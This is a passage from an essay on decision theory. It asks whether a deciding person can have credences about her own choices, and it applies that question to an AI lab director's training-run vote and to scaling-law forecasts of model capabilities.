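On this account, if the training run and waiting seem equally good to the director, she is equally confident that she will choose either one. If a test result makes training look better, she becomes more confident that she will choose it. When she is certain of one decision, she has made it. Joyce admits that this would be wishful thinking if the director's beliefs about her choice did not cause her to make it.

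Joyce concluded that option credences are needed to explain what causes people to act, but not to justify what they do. Liu and Price question one step of his argument, since the director can believe that she would order the run if she decided to, without having any credence that she will decide to. Joyce's case therefore rests mostly on his picture of deliberation, in which gradually strengthening beliefs about the decision play the role that others assign to intentions.

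The idea that a prediction can make itself true fits certainty better than intermediate credences. A developer's certainty that she will order a training run can make it true that she will, but a credence of 0.7 doesn't make anything true. One could call that credence accurate if she goes ahead about seven times in ten when she leans this strongly. But that is an ordinary fact about her, and her past conduct is evidence for it.

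Joyce (2007), unlike Hájek, argued in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that deciders can create evidence about their present acts that outweighs whatever earlier correlations suggest. He limited this freedom to acts that the person is deliberating about now and regards as depending only on her decision. A director who follows Hájek takes the past rate of seven approvals in ten into account, and a regulator could fairly score her forecast against an outsider's. A director who follows Joyce may disregard that rate. Her 0.7 probability of approval describes how far her decision has got, and if a test result moves it to 0.2 next week, that doesn't show that she was wrong.

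### Finding a use for option credences

Spohn objected that option credences play no part in choosing. Rabinowicz replied that they might help a decider allocate her time. A director with nine proposals could reasonably give little thought to one that looks unattractive and that she thinks she is very unlikely to approve. This is risky because a proposal she ignores is likely to stay improbable whatever its merits, but people have to ration their attention.

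Spohn replied, in a private comment that Rabinowicz printed, that this treats decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate. He thought decision theory entirely inadequate for that purpose, and believed that no adequate theory of deliberation existed. But his reply doesn't show that option credences are useless to someone who hasn't yet ranked her options.

Rabinowicz also mentions a case where ranking the options seems to require option credences. A driver must leave the motorway at the second of two exits that look the same, and he is so absent-minded that at either exit he can't tell whether he has already passed one. To judge whether to turn off, he needs to know how likely it is that this is the second exit, and that depends on how likely he was to drive past the first. He would have faced the first exit with the same beliefs and aims he has now, so any estimate of what he did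 there is also an estimate of what he is about to do. Few boards forget their past decisions this way, but the example shows that some decision problems are hard even to state without an option credence.

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides further examples. In one standard solution, correlated equilibrium, players act on a shared signal, and the usual presentation assumes that everyone knows each player's probabilities for every act, including their own. Another solution allows for a small chance that any player will make an unintended move, and each player must allow for this in her own case too. Rabinowicz thought game theorists could often assume less, since a player usually needs to believe only that the other players are rational, but he was unsure whether they could do without the assumption behind correlated equilibrium. Levi held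 to his thesis despite such theories. He took them as evidence of its importance, since game theorists would have to find out which parts of their theories they could keep.

### Deciding as a change of credence

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave option credences a much larger role in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, where deliberating consists of revising them step by step. The decider starts with a credence in each option, and these credences add up to 1. Pacuit explains in the lecture slides *Models of Strategic Reasoning* that Skyrms calls this assignment of credences a state of indecision.

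She first works out the value of the status quo, the average value of her options weighted by her credences in them. Then she compares each option with that average. If the option is worth more, the difference is its "covetability"; if not, its covetability is zero. *Deliberation Dynamics*, a website that simulates the model, gives the rule for the next step:

new credence = (k × old credence + the option's covetability) ÷ (k + the sum of all covetabilities)

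The constant k, which Pacuit labels the "index of caution", determines how slowly she moves towards options that look better than the status quo.

Suppose waiting is worth 10 to the director and training is worth 6, so waiting is again worth 4 more. She starts with a credence of 1/2 in each, and k is 2. The status quo is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so waiting has a covetability of 2 and training has none. Her new credence in waiting is (2 × 0.5 + 2) ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.75, and she repeats the calculation with the updated credences.

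| Step | Credence that she will wait | Value of the status quo | Covetability of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 9.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |

With k at 8, she would have reached only 0.6 after the first step. Each step is smaller than the last because the status quo improves as she comes to expect the better option. With the original k, she would need 49 steps to reach 0.99 and would never reach 1, so every step satisfies the weak thesis but violates the strong one. Computer versions of the model stop when the credences are nearly settled.

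Spohn could fairly say that the director didn't need the model, since she could see from the start that 10 is more than 6. The model becomes useful when the values of the options change with her credences, because then there is no fixed ranking.

### A rival that forecasts the laboratory

Suppose a rival laboratory has already made its plans for the year based on what it expected the director to do. The rival forecasts well, so she thinks the chance that it expected her to train is 0.9 if she trains and 0.1 if she waits. Waiting is worth 4 to her either way. Training is worth 10 if the rival expected her to wait, because she will have the market to herself, and 0 if it expected her to train, because it will have a competing model ready.

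Jeffrey's evidential decision theory values each option by what is likely to be true if one takes it. Training has a 0.1 chance of 10, so it is worth 1, and she should wait. Her credence that she will train doesn't appear in this sum, but the 0.9 and the 0.1 may depend on it. A conditional probability is usually defined as the probability that both things happen divided by the probability of the condition. Here the condition is that she trains, so the 0.9 is undefined without a credence that she will train.

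Evidential theorists can avoid this by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Rabinowicz and Hájek both accept that solution, and Hájek had long recommended it for other reasons. Rabinowicz reports that Jeffrey himself came to allow that a person might have probabilities for some propositions and none for others. But an agent's other credences can still determine her option credences. Suppose the director also thinks there is a 0.9 chance that she will train if the rival expected it, and a 0.1 chance if it didn't. Together with the first two figures, these are consistent only with a credence of 0.5 that she will train.

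Causal decision theory is harder to apply without option credences. Its supporters argue that the rival has already made its plans and that nothing the director does now can change them. She should therefore value training using her credence that the rival expected it, without conditioning on her own choice. But that credence depends on what she thinks she will do. If her credence in training is 0.7, her credence that the rival expected it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Training is then worth 0.34 × 10 = 3.4, and she should wait. If her credence in training is 0.2, her credence that the rival expected it is 0.26, training is worth 7.4, and she should train. Without an option credence she cannot work out what training is worth, which is why Hájek thinks causal decision theory needs option credences too.

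The example also shows the instability that Rabinowicz cited as another use for them. As the director leans toward waiting, she thinks it more likely that the rival expected her to wait, so training looks better, but as she leans toward training, it looks worse. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the classic case in 1978, in which a man tries to avoid Death by choosing between two cities, knowing that Death is good at predicting where he will go. According to a note in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Skyrms used a problem of the same form, about a mean demon, in his early work on the dynamics of deliberation.

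Under Skyrms's rule, with k at 2, the director's credence that she will train the system moves from 0.7 to 0.58, then 0.61, then 0.62, and approaches 0.625. At that point training and waiting are both worth 4, neither is more attractive than the status quo, and deliberation stops. Frank Arntzenius, whose "deliberational decision theory" develops Skyrms's idea, accepts such a result. He holds that to decide to do one's possible acts with certain probabilities is to end rational deliberation with those credences. A director might complain that she has to sign the order or leave it unsigned, and that she can't work out which to do from a credence of 0.625.

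Joyce's warning about bad reasoning doesn't rule out her calculation. She treats the fact that she will probably train as evidence about a rival that has tried to predict her, not as a reason to train, and it is reasonable to consider the rival's plans. Still, she is basing her vote partly on a forecast of that vote, which is the kind of circular reasoning Gaifman wanted to forbid.

Levi answered that cases requiring option credences "are not proper decision problems." He was discussing Newcomb's problem, in which someone chooses between taking one box and taking two after a reliable predictor has filled them according to its forecast. Levi noted that people usually describe the predictor's reliability as the chance that the player takes one box given that the predictor forecast it, whereas the player needs the chance of the forecast given the choice. Converting one into the other requires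 an unconditional probability for the forecast, which in turn yields probabilities for the player's own options, and the thesis rules these out.

Levi's answer allows that such a rival could exist. If the director knows the chance of each plan given each option, as she did when she had only the first 0.9 and 0.1, Levi can solve her decision problem, and on the theories he accepts she should wait. He rejects the further question that causal theorists ask, which is how likely each plan is whatever she does. His position is consistent, but it presupposes the strong thesis and so cannot support it. It also makes the thesis harder to accept, because rivals do try to anticipate each other, and a director may reasonably want to know what hers has already done.

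Even evidential theorists have found option credences useful. According to Rabinowicz, Ellery Eells defended the evidential view by arguing that a person who keeps track of her own inclinations gradually learns from them what her choice would otherwise have told her. If the rival based its forecast on her inclinations and she knows what they are, her final vote gives her no further evidence about the forecast, and the evidential value of training moves towards its causal value. Howard Sobel criticized the argument, and such cases are still disputed. Fusco (2023), for example, defended causal decision theory against a formal argument by Adam Elga partly by appealing to decision dependence, the way an option's value can vary with the decider's credence that she will take it.

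### Resolving to do something difficult

Hájek's usual example is the choice of a wine, which a diner makes and carries out at once. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply in the same volume as his paper, argued that easy choices like this hide the real problem. She borrowed a harder example from Berislav Marušić. Someone is thinking of running a marathon, which will take months of training, and has kept 30 per cent of her past resolutions to exercise. Believing that she will succeed would go against the evidence, but if she believes that she will probably fail, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. And if she resolved to do only what she was likely to do, she would never attempt anything difficult.

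Vavova compared this runner with another who always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30 per cent chance of getting a place in the race, because organizers award places by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. But the first runner would be mistaken to think of her own 30 per cent chance in the way the second does, because she can decide whether to keep training but not whether to win a lottery. She might even cause her own failure by treating her perseverance as a matter of luck.

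It would also be a mistake to ignore the figure, because smokers who forget how hard it is to quit may try it without support, in a stressful month, and fail for that reason. Vavova therefore rejects the strong thesis in favor of a position she calls "deliberation complicates prediction." On this view, someone making a decision has credences about what she will do, but they shouldn't affect her thinking in the way they would affect an onlooker's.

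She sketched two ways to make this precise. The runner might accept that the statistical chance of failure is high but have a lower credence that she will fail, because the matter is up to her. This violates a widely held principle that one's credence should match the known chance. Alternatively, the runner might make the same estimate as the bookmaker but hold it less firmly.

The first suggestion is hard to accept. The 30 per cent comes from earlier resolutions that were just as much up to the runner as this one, so she can't raise it just by pointing out that she is free. Vavova gives no rule for how large the adjustment should be, and a laboratory that had met 30 per cent of its announced dates could use the same reasoning to claim any figure it liked for its next date. The second suggestion avoids this problem because it leaves the estimate unchanged.

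Vavova's cases also differ from the vote that Levi and Hájek were arguing about. The runner can decide today whether to enter, but whether she finishes depends on her choices on many later mornings, and Levi always allowed that people can predict their later choices. Similarly, the directors can vote for the training run in an afternoon, but to get the model they must keep paying for the run for months, including the weeks when it is going badly.

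## Knowing what you will do by deciding it

A week before the vote, a colleague asks the director, "Are you going to order the run?" She will probably think about the cost and the latest test results, make up her mind, and then answer, although she could instead look up her record, which shows that she approved seven of the last ten large runs. Once she answers, both of them will know what she is going to do without having looked at her record. Some philosophers think people normally know their own actions this way. They agree with Hájek that a decider can have an opinion about what she will do, and with Levi that she doesn't form it by predicting herself.

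### Looking through the question

Richard Moran developed this position in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), starting with beliefs. If somebody asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain today, you search your memory. If they ask whether you believe it is raining now, you look out of the window. Liu and Price, discussing this example, say that you look through the question about your belief to what the belief is about. Moran calls this transparency, a term he took from Roy Edgley. It holds only for your own present beliefs. To find out what someone else believes, or what you used to believe, you need evidence about a person's mind.

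Moran explained transparency by distinguishing two kinds of inquiry. A theoretical inquiry, such as a psychologist might conduct about a patient, ends in a true description of somebody's state of mind. A deliberative inquiry ends when a person forms an attitude of her own. If you ask someone what she believes, she normally asks herself what to believe and answers by working out what is true. Moran thought action worked the same way. If you ask her what she is going to do now, she asks herself what to do and considers what is desirable and feasible. Once she has decided, she can tell other people, which gives them ordinary knowledge about her.

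Moran accepted that people can sometimes know their future behaviour by prediction alone. But he denied that anyone could treat her whole mental life as something to predict, because someone who only gathered data about her own judgements would never have made any judgements to gather data about.

Liu and Price argue that Levi's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction", describes one case of transparency. They argue that a person who is making up her mind about something can't also discover by theoretical inquiry what she thinks about it. This applies both to a detective deciding whether to believe that the butler is guilty and to a director deciding whether to order a training run. So while the director is deciding, she has no credence, based on evidence about herself, that she will order the run.

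This conclusion is narrower than the strong thesis because it allows credences that come from unfinished deliberation. If the director has weighed most of the considerations and is leaning towards the run, she can say that she will probably order it. But she can't have a credence of 0.7 just because she approved seven of the last ten runs.

Hájek found it odd that the person with the best evidence about a choice should be the only one without a credence in it. Liu and Price reply that the decider has a way of knowing her choice that nobody else has, and that while she is using it she can't also rely on the ways other people would know it. So in Hájek's example of the anonymous file, a director who learns that the file describes her loses her estimate of the choice while she is deciding, even though the facts in the file haven't changed.

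### Toast today and toast tomorrow

Liu and Price illustrate the difference between deciding and predicting with a guest at a bed and breakfast. On the first morning the owner asks whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. If he says he will have toast today and doesn't eat it, she can still charge him for it. If he says he expects to order some tomorrow and then doesn't, she can complain about his guess but can't charge him. After a week of wrong guesses, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order any today.

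He might struggle to answer both questions for practical reasons. He may be unable to think about both at once, his order may leave nothing to guess, or his expectation may keep changing while he makes up his mind. Liu and Price compare the first difficulty to a machine that makes random choices by unplugging its own processor and tossing it like a coin. It can't estimate the result during the toss, but a machine with a separate coin could. If people were like the first machine, only the way their brains happen to work would stop them from predicting their choices while deciding.

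Following Moran, Liu and Price think there is a deeper obstacle. To a guest who is placing his order, "Do you expect to order toast?" is the same question as "Will you have toast?"

The example is easy to accept partly because nobody needs to forecast their own breakfast order. In the earlier example, however, a rival laboratory has tried to predict the director's vote, and she must estimate what it predicted to decide how to vote. Her record is good evidence of that, because the rival has seen it too. If she also knows how often the rival correctly predicts each kind of vote, her estimate of its forecast implies a credence about how she will vote. Liu and Price seem unable to rule out that credence without also forbidding her to estimate the rival's forecast.

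### An opinion under revision

Hájek also objected that the director's credence would vanish when she began to deliberate, although she had received no new evidence. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. They imagine that Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it until she found new evidence at lunch, which she is still thinking over. A policeman who reported that she is still 75 per cent confident would be misleading, and he has no better figure to give. While Marple is undecided about the butler's guilt, she is also undecided about whether he will strike again. In the same way, the director's forecast of the model is unsettled while she is deciding about the run.

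But Marple has new evidence to consider, and the director may have none. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and use transparency to explain it. They say the director has lost her credence because she has moved from a theoretical inquiry to a deliberative one. A Bayesian could also question whether Marple has lost hers. In the garden she presumably still thinks the butler is more likely than the vicar to be the murderer, so she still has an opinion, though an unsettled one. If so, the example shows only that it is hard to put a number on a credence while someone is revising it, which Hájek could accept.

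### Whether Joyce and Levi disagree

Joyce holds that a person deliberates by forming beliefs about her own decision, which strengthen until she has decided. He presented this as a rejection of Levi's thesis, but Liu and Price think the disagreement is mostly about words. Levi and Ramsey hold that a belief is supposed to match the world, and the believer should change it if it doesn't, whereas an intention is supposed to make the world match it. Joyce counts intentions as a special kind of belief, so on his account a director who is forming an intention is also coming to predict what she will do. Levi would not deny that she forms intentions, and Joyce lets her ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do.

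Liu and Price also think Joyce's account is incomplete. He held that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but didn't explain why. They imagine a coin with a sentence printed on each face saying that this face has come up. The sentence visible after the toss will always be true, yet people can still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. So the fact that a belief will make itself true doesn't explain why a decider may ignore the evidence against it.

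Liu and Price explain this by transparency. During deliberation, the director's reasons for and against the run produce her credence that she will order it, so it would be backwards to count that credence among the reasons. She could still order the run to prove an old prediction of hers right, but then her reason would be that she once made the prediction. Liu and Price therefore think Joyce understated the point when he said that a deliberating person need not follow the evidence about her own choice. In their view, she is no longer asking a question that such evidence could answer.

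This reconciliation seems right for Joyce and Levi, but it doesn't extend to Hájek. He thinks the director's past approvals should affect her credence, so his disagreement is about how she should form it, not just about what to call it.

### Knowledge through intention

Elizabeth Anscombe described a similar kind of self-knowledge in *Intention* (1957). She held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and that this knowledge is practical because it comes from deciding what to do. Marušić's *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012) gives the example of someone who goes to the park every Wednesday afternoon. It would be absurd for her to settle whether she is going today by reasoning that it is Wednesday. Normally she would think about whether she wants to go and whether she has promised to be somewhere else. A detective following her could reasonably use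 the day of the week to predict that she will go.

David Velleman, whose idea of epistemic freedom Joyce adopted, held that an intention is a belief of this self-confirming kind, supported by evidence even though the person didn't reach it by considering evidence. He added that a person is entitled to intend something only if she has reason to believe that she will do it if she intends to.

Knowledge through intention is therefore most secure when the act is easy. If the director only has to sign an order, her intention to sign it is nearly conclusive evidence that she will. It is much weaker evidence that she will still be paying for the run in eighteen months, when the results are disappointing and another team wants the chips.

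Marušić argues that evidence of this kind defeats practical knowledge. He compares such knowledge to the result of a long calculation. Someone who calculates correctly knows the answer without needing evidence that she is good at mathematics. But if an equally good mathematician gets a different result, she no longer knows it, even if she was right. He also points out that otherwise other people could acquire practical knowledge too easily. If a smoker knew he would quit because he had decided to, an outsider who knew this would also know that he would quit, whatever the statistics about smokers showed.

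### Resolving against the odds

Many important decisions are difficult in this way. Marušić considers a smoker who decides to quit after reading in a medical journal that most people who succeed have tried several times, often as many as eight to ten. He has no reason to think he differs from other smokers. If he believes he will quit, he is going against the evidence. But if he believes he will probably fail, his decision doesn't seem serious. He can't sincerely tell his family that he won't smoke again, and he seems to have little reason to move his restaurant booking to the non-smoking section.

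A lower degree of belief doesn't solve the problem. Marušić supposes that, on the evidence, a couple has a 0.66 chance of staying together for life. If a friend's train had a 0.66 chance of being on time, nobody could sincerely assert that it would be, and he thinks that chance is also too low for a sincere wedding vow.

Marušić's solution is to judge a person's belief about what they will do by different standards when the action is up to them. A smoker's doctor should predict from the statistics whether he will quit, but the smoker should decide what to do and, if he has good enough reasons to quit, believe that he will. Marušić calls an action "up to us" if we could fail to do it only by ceasing to try. Quitting meets that definition, since nobody else can make the smoker light a cigarette. In *evidence agency and bad faith*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he adds that an action is still up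 to someone who is tempted not to do it, because a person who gives in is exercising their freedom. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, makes the more cautious claim that practical reasons "partly determine" whether such a belief is rational.

Evidentialists, who hold that people should believe only what their evidence supports, can reply that the smoker shouldn't decide to quit if he will probably fail. Marušić objects that this would also rule out deciding to learn Chinese or save for a house when the odds are poor. The reply also doesn't help someone who has already decided. A person who shouldn't have walked into a minefield may still do best to stand still once in it. Finally, Marušić thinks the reply relies on the wrong kind of reason, since people should decide whether to do something by asking whether it is worth doing.

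These objections count against banning difficult decisions, but they don't show that the smoker has to believe he will succeed. He might intend to quit while thinking he probably won't. Marušić replies that the smoker would then have to be ready to say, "I will quit, and it is likely that I won't", which is close to saying "It's raining, but I believe it isn't." Marušić adds that someone who expects to fail should hedge, and so can't rationally act as if he will succeed.

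The point about hedging is weak, because hedging can be part of a serious attempt. The smoker can throw away his cigarettes, book the non-smoking table and also arrange to see a counsellor if he relapses. He would have less reason to make that arrangement if he simply believed that he would succeed. Similarly, a director can commit money to a difficult project and keep the old model on sale in case the project fails.

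### An announcement of a system by 2028

These philosophers were writing about individuals, but their arguments also bear on a laboratory's announcements if we still treat the laboratory as a single decider. Suppose that after the vote the director says, "We will have this system by 2028." If asked why, she might reply that customers need it. That answer is sensible because she is expressing a decision, to which her reasons for acting are relevant. An outsider who made the same forecast for the same reason would be engaging in wishful thinking. So one can criticize her announcement by arguing either that the laboratory shouldn't build the system or that it won't succeed.

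But she can't decide that the system will exist. By Marušić's definition, that is up to her laboratory only if the one way it could fail is to stop trying. A laboratory can keep trying until the end of 2028 and still fail because the method doesn't work or the power supply arrives late. It can decide to begin the project and keep paying for it, but it can only hope that the project succeeds.

Suppose that, judging by similar projects, there is a 0.6 chance that the laboratory will keep paying for the work until 2028, and a 0.5 chance that the work will produce the system if it does. If the system can't exist without the work, an outsider should give it a 0.3 chance (0.6 × 0.5). On Marušić's view, the director may believe outright that the laboratory will keep paying, because that is up to it. But she would still have only a 0.5 chance of getting the system, and he thought even 0.66 was too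 low for saying flatly that a train would be on time. So his argument would let her disagree with the outsider about whether the laboratory will persist, but it wouldn't justify her saying that it "will" build the system.

In another of Marušić's examples, you invite a friend to dinner although you think she probably won't be able to come. You can accept for planning purposes that she will be there, and cook enough for her. But you can't sincerely tell your son that she is coming, and you can't decide that she is. A director who hires a sales team for the 2028 system may be planning in the same way, without believing that the system will be ready. Marušić also notes that people can aim at things that aren't up to them. The director's announcement could therefore be sincere as a target, as long as she doesn't present it as a forecast.

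Alternatively, she could announce only that the laboratory will try. Marušić distrusts this weaker commitment. If trying to quit allows the smoker to light a cigarette whenever he really wants one, he has hardly decided anything. If it doesn't, trying is almost as difficult as quitting, and the statistics give him reason to doubt he will do that too. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, defend such promises with the example of an Olympic luger whose daughter asks her to promise that she will win. The luger can promise only to try, because she can't control how well her competitors do, so her promise doesn't show any lack of commitment.

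The director is in the luger's position on the engineering and the smoker's on the money. If she says "we will try", she no longer claims that the method will work, but she still claims that the laboratory will persist. If it has abandoned similar projects before, that is evidence against that claim.

D’Cruz and Kalef also apply the evidentialist objection to promises, which invite other people to rely on them. They argue that someone with an unreliable car shouldn't promise to meet a friend at the station at five. If he promises only to try, the friend knows to make other plans. They hold Professor Procrastinate to the same standard. He is a stock character in philosophy, who is considering whether to promise a book review after years of missed deadlines. Marušić had said that Procrastinate could responsibly make the promise if he took his record seriously when planning the work, and so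 came to believe that he would write the review. If anyone complained, Procrastinate could point to how important he thought the review was. D’Cruz and Kalef answer that its importance gives him a good reason to try to write it, but doesn't entitle him to invite an editor to depend on it.

Evidentialists allow that deciding usually requires less evidence than promising. Someone who is only making a resolution may even be better off not thinking about the odds, if doing so would weaken their resolve. So the directors can reasonably vote for a project that will probably fail, and the evidentialist objection applies mainly when they tell other people to expect success. An announced date is usually a weaker commitment than a promise, but investors and customers may still rely on it.

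According to D’Cruz and Kalef, someone with a poor record can make the promise if she has evidence that this time is different, such as a plan unlike the ones that usually fail. But they warn that wishful thinking often affects such judgements. A laboratory that had missed three announced dates could explain what it had changed before announcing a fourth. Outsiders could then also raise their estimates of its chances of meeting the date. They would have no reason to do so if the director told them only how much the system mattered to her.

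## Which parts of a model forecast depend on the developer's choice

An announcement such as "We will have this system by 2028" combines a prediction about what a laboratory will decide with a prediction about what will result. To separate the two, let C be a particular capability, such as finishing without help a software project that would take a skilled engineer three months. Before the directors vote on the large training run, their head of training thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a system with C will exist by 2028 if the laboratory does the run, and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. The directors and the outsider both accept his figures.

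### What an unconditional forecast gives away

The outsider has been watching the laboratory's chip orders and thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the directors will order the run. He therefore thinks the chance that a system with C will exist by 2028 is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

On Levi's view, the directors may state the 0.6 and the 0.1 but not the 0.45, because the 0.45 is an average of the other two, weighted by the chance of each vote.

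If the laboratory published all three figures anyway, anybody could recover the weight by the same calculation as before: (0.45 − 0.1) ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.7. This matters even to someone who rejects the thesis, because a laboratory that publishes an unconditional forecast alongside its conditional ones reveals to its rivals how it is leaning, whether or not it means to.

A partial disclosure reveals less about the directors' credence in the run, but often something. Suppose the laboratory publishes only the 0.45 overall chance of C and the 0.1 chance of C without the run. The chance of C given the run can't exceed 1, so the directors' credence in the run must be at least 0.35 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.39. If everyone knows that C is impossible without the run, readers can infer from the 0.45 alone that the directors think the run at least 45 per cent likely. Hájek similarly notes that someone who is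 0.9 confident of going somewhere on holiday can't be more than 0.9 confident of going to Italy.

A third option makes it harder to infer the credence in the large run from the forecast. If the directors could also order a medium-sized run that gives C a 0.3 chance, a forecast of 0.45 would fit any credence in the large run from 0.5 to 0.7. Rounding also makes the inference harder when the run has little effect on the chance of C. If that chance is 0.30 with the run and 0.25 without it, an announced forecast of 0.28 implies a credence of 0.6 in the run, but if the laboratory rounded the forecast to two decimal places, the credence could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.

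This also limits how much the thesis restricts a laboratory's forecasts. The unconditional chance of C lies between its chance with the run and its chance without it, however likely the directors are to approve the run. If the run would raise the chance of C only from 0.25 to 0.30, the directors can tell investors that the chance is between 25 and 30 per cent without any view about their own vote, and few investors would want a more precise answer. In the main example they could say only that it is between 10 and 60 per cent, which is nearly useless. The difference between the two conditional figures is a fair measure of how much a forecast depends on the developer's choice.

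### Choosing a run and getting a capability

The directors can choose whether to order the run, set its budget or put a finished model on sale, but they can't choose whether C appears. Even if they order everything the head of training asks for, there is a 0.4 chance that C won't appear by 2028. The thesis restricts their forecast of C only because C depends on the run.

Better prediction would shrink this difference. If the chance of C were 1 with the run and 0 without it, the credence in C would equal the credence in the run. Choosing the run would amount to choosing C, and the directors could no more forecast C than their own choice. The thesis therefore rules out the most forecasts for a developer who can predict exactly what each run will produce, so it matters how close developers have come to doing that.

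### Predicting what a run will produce

Developers are best at predicting loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Training reduces it directly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) traces the history: Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that errors fall predictably as models and datasets grow, and Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found predictable relationships between loss and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the form that Hoffmann's group recommended and that most developers still use:

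loss = e + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. The other symbols are constants, and e is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A developer estimates the constants from small training runs, then enters the N and D of the large run. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it predicted the loss of its model GPT-4 by extrapolating from much smaller models.

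Developers can't tell from a model's loss whether it has the abilities they care about. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues and Wei and colleagues argued that researchers could not predict the abilities of large models from those of small ones, because some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. Others, including Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, replied that the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tasks. Steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in the score if, for example, a task has ten steps and earns a mark only when all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time passes about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time passes about 35 per cent of the time.

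OpenAI had also extrapolated a benchmark score. It fitted a curve to smaller models' pass rates on a set of programming problems and forecast GPT-4's pass rate from models trained with a thousand times less compute (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). The average pass rate followed the curve, although results on individual problems could get worse as models grew.

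Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, then proposed a simple law that goes straight from compute to accuracy:

−log(accuracy) = A ÷ compute^α

If the negative logarithm of a model's score halves with each tenfold increase in compute, a score of 50 per cent would rise to 71 per cent after one such increase and 84 per cent after two. Researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted a law of this form to the smaller runs for each of twelve benchmarks, and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about 2 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on a set of school mathematics problems.

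In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39 per cent) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also change with the experimental setup. On one set of common-sense questions, larger models did not consistently do better in one study, but scores followed a clean scaling law in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices.

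These findings are compatible. Lourie and colleagues related scores to loss, whereas Krajewski and colleagues argue that going through an intermediate quantity such as loss compounds the errors. The Apple group also held most of its training recipe fixed, and Lourie and colleagues advise investigators to verify a law in their own setting before relying on it. The head of training can do this by checking his curve against his laboratory's last five models, and if C were a score on a familiar benchmark, his 0.6 might be very well founded.

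There are two reasons to doubt the head of training's forecast of this C. The first is the gap in compute between the models he fits and the one he is forecasting. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found, on one benchmark, that forecasts became unreliable unless the largest model used for fitting was within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. A run ten times the size of the last one is within that range. The second reason is more serious. If small models never finish a three-month project, he has no trend to fit. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within 5 points of guessing because their results were too noisy. If every earlier model scores zero on C, he has to forecast something easier and then guess how it relates to C.

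### The stage after pretraining

Those laws mostly describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, noted that developers had increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between OpenAI's models o1 and o3 without any method of prediction comparable to the one for pretraining. They proposed an S-shaped curve:

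success rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ K)^B)

K is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) of one model's training on mathematics problems closely matched the model's results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This was an easier forecast than one about C because the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

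Their other results show that the ceiling depended on the recipe, which the phrase "if we do the run" leaves open. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and methods that led on small budgets could fall behind on large ones. So two large runs at the same price may have quite different chances of producing C, and a head of training who puts the chance at 0.6 before anyone has settled the recipe is averaging over choices that his own team will make.

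The shape of the curve can also be uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two laws, one in which scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute and one in which they level off. Their predictions diverged only beyond the range of compute used to fit them. When the researchers nearly doubled the compute, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the steady rise, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which checked fitted laws against runs with ten or a hundred times more compute, argued that not every training environment has a scaling law.

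Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how a forecast based on past trends can miss the effect of a developer's decision to build a larger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) reported "a striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills and found a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic's own index of capabilities had followed a remarkably clear trend until Mythos scored above it, which he thought unsurprising because Mythos was larger than its predecessors. Anyone who had extended the trend line would have guessed too low. Someone who knew that Anthropic had decided to build a larger model had a reason to guess higher, and the people who made that decision were the first to know.

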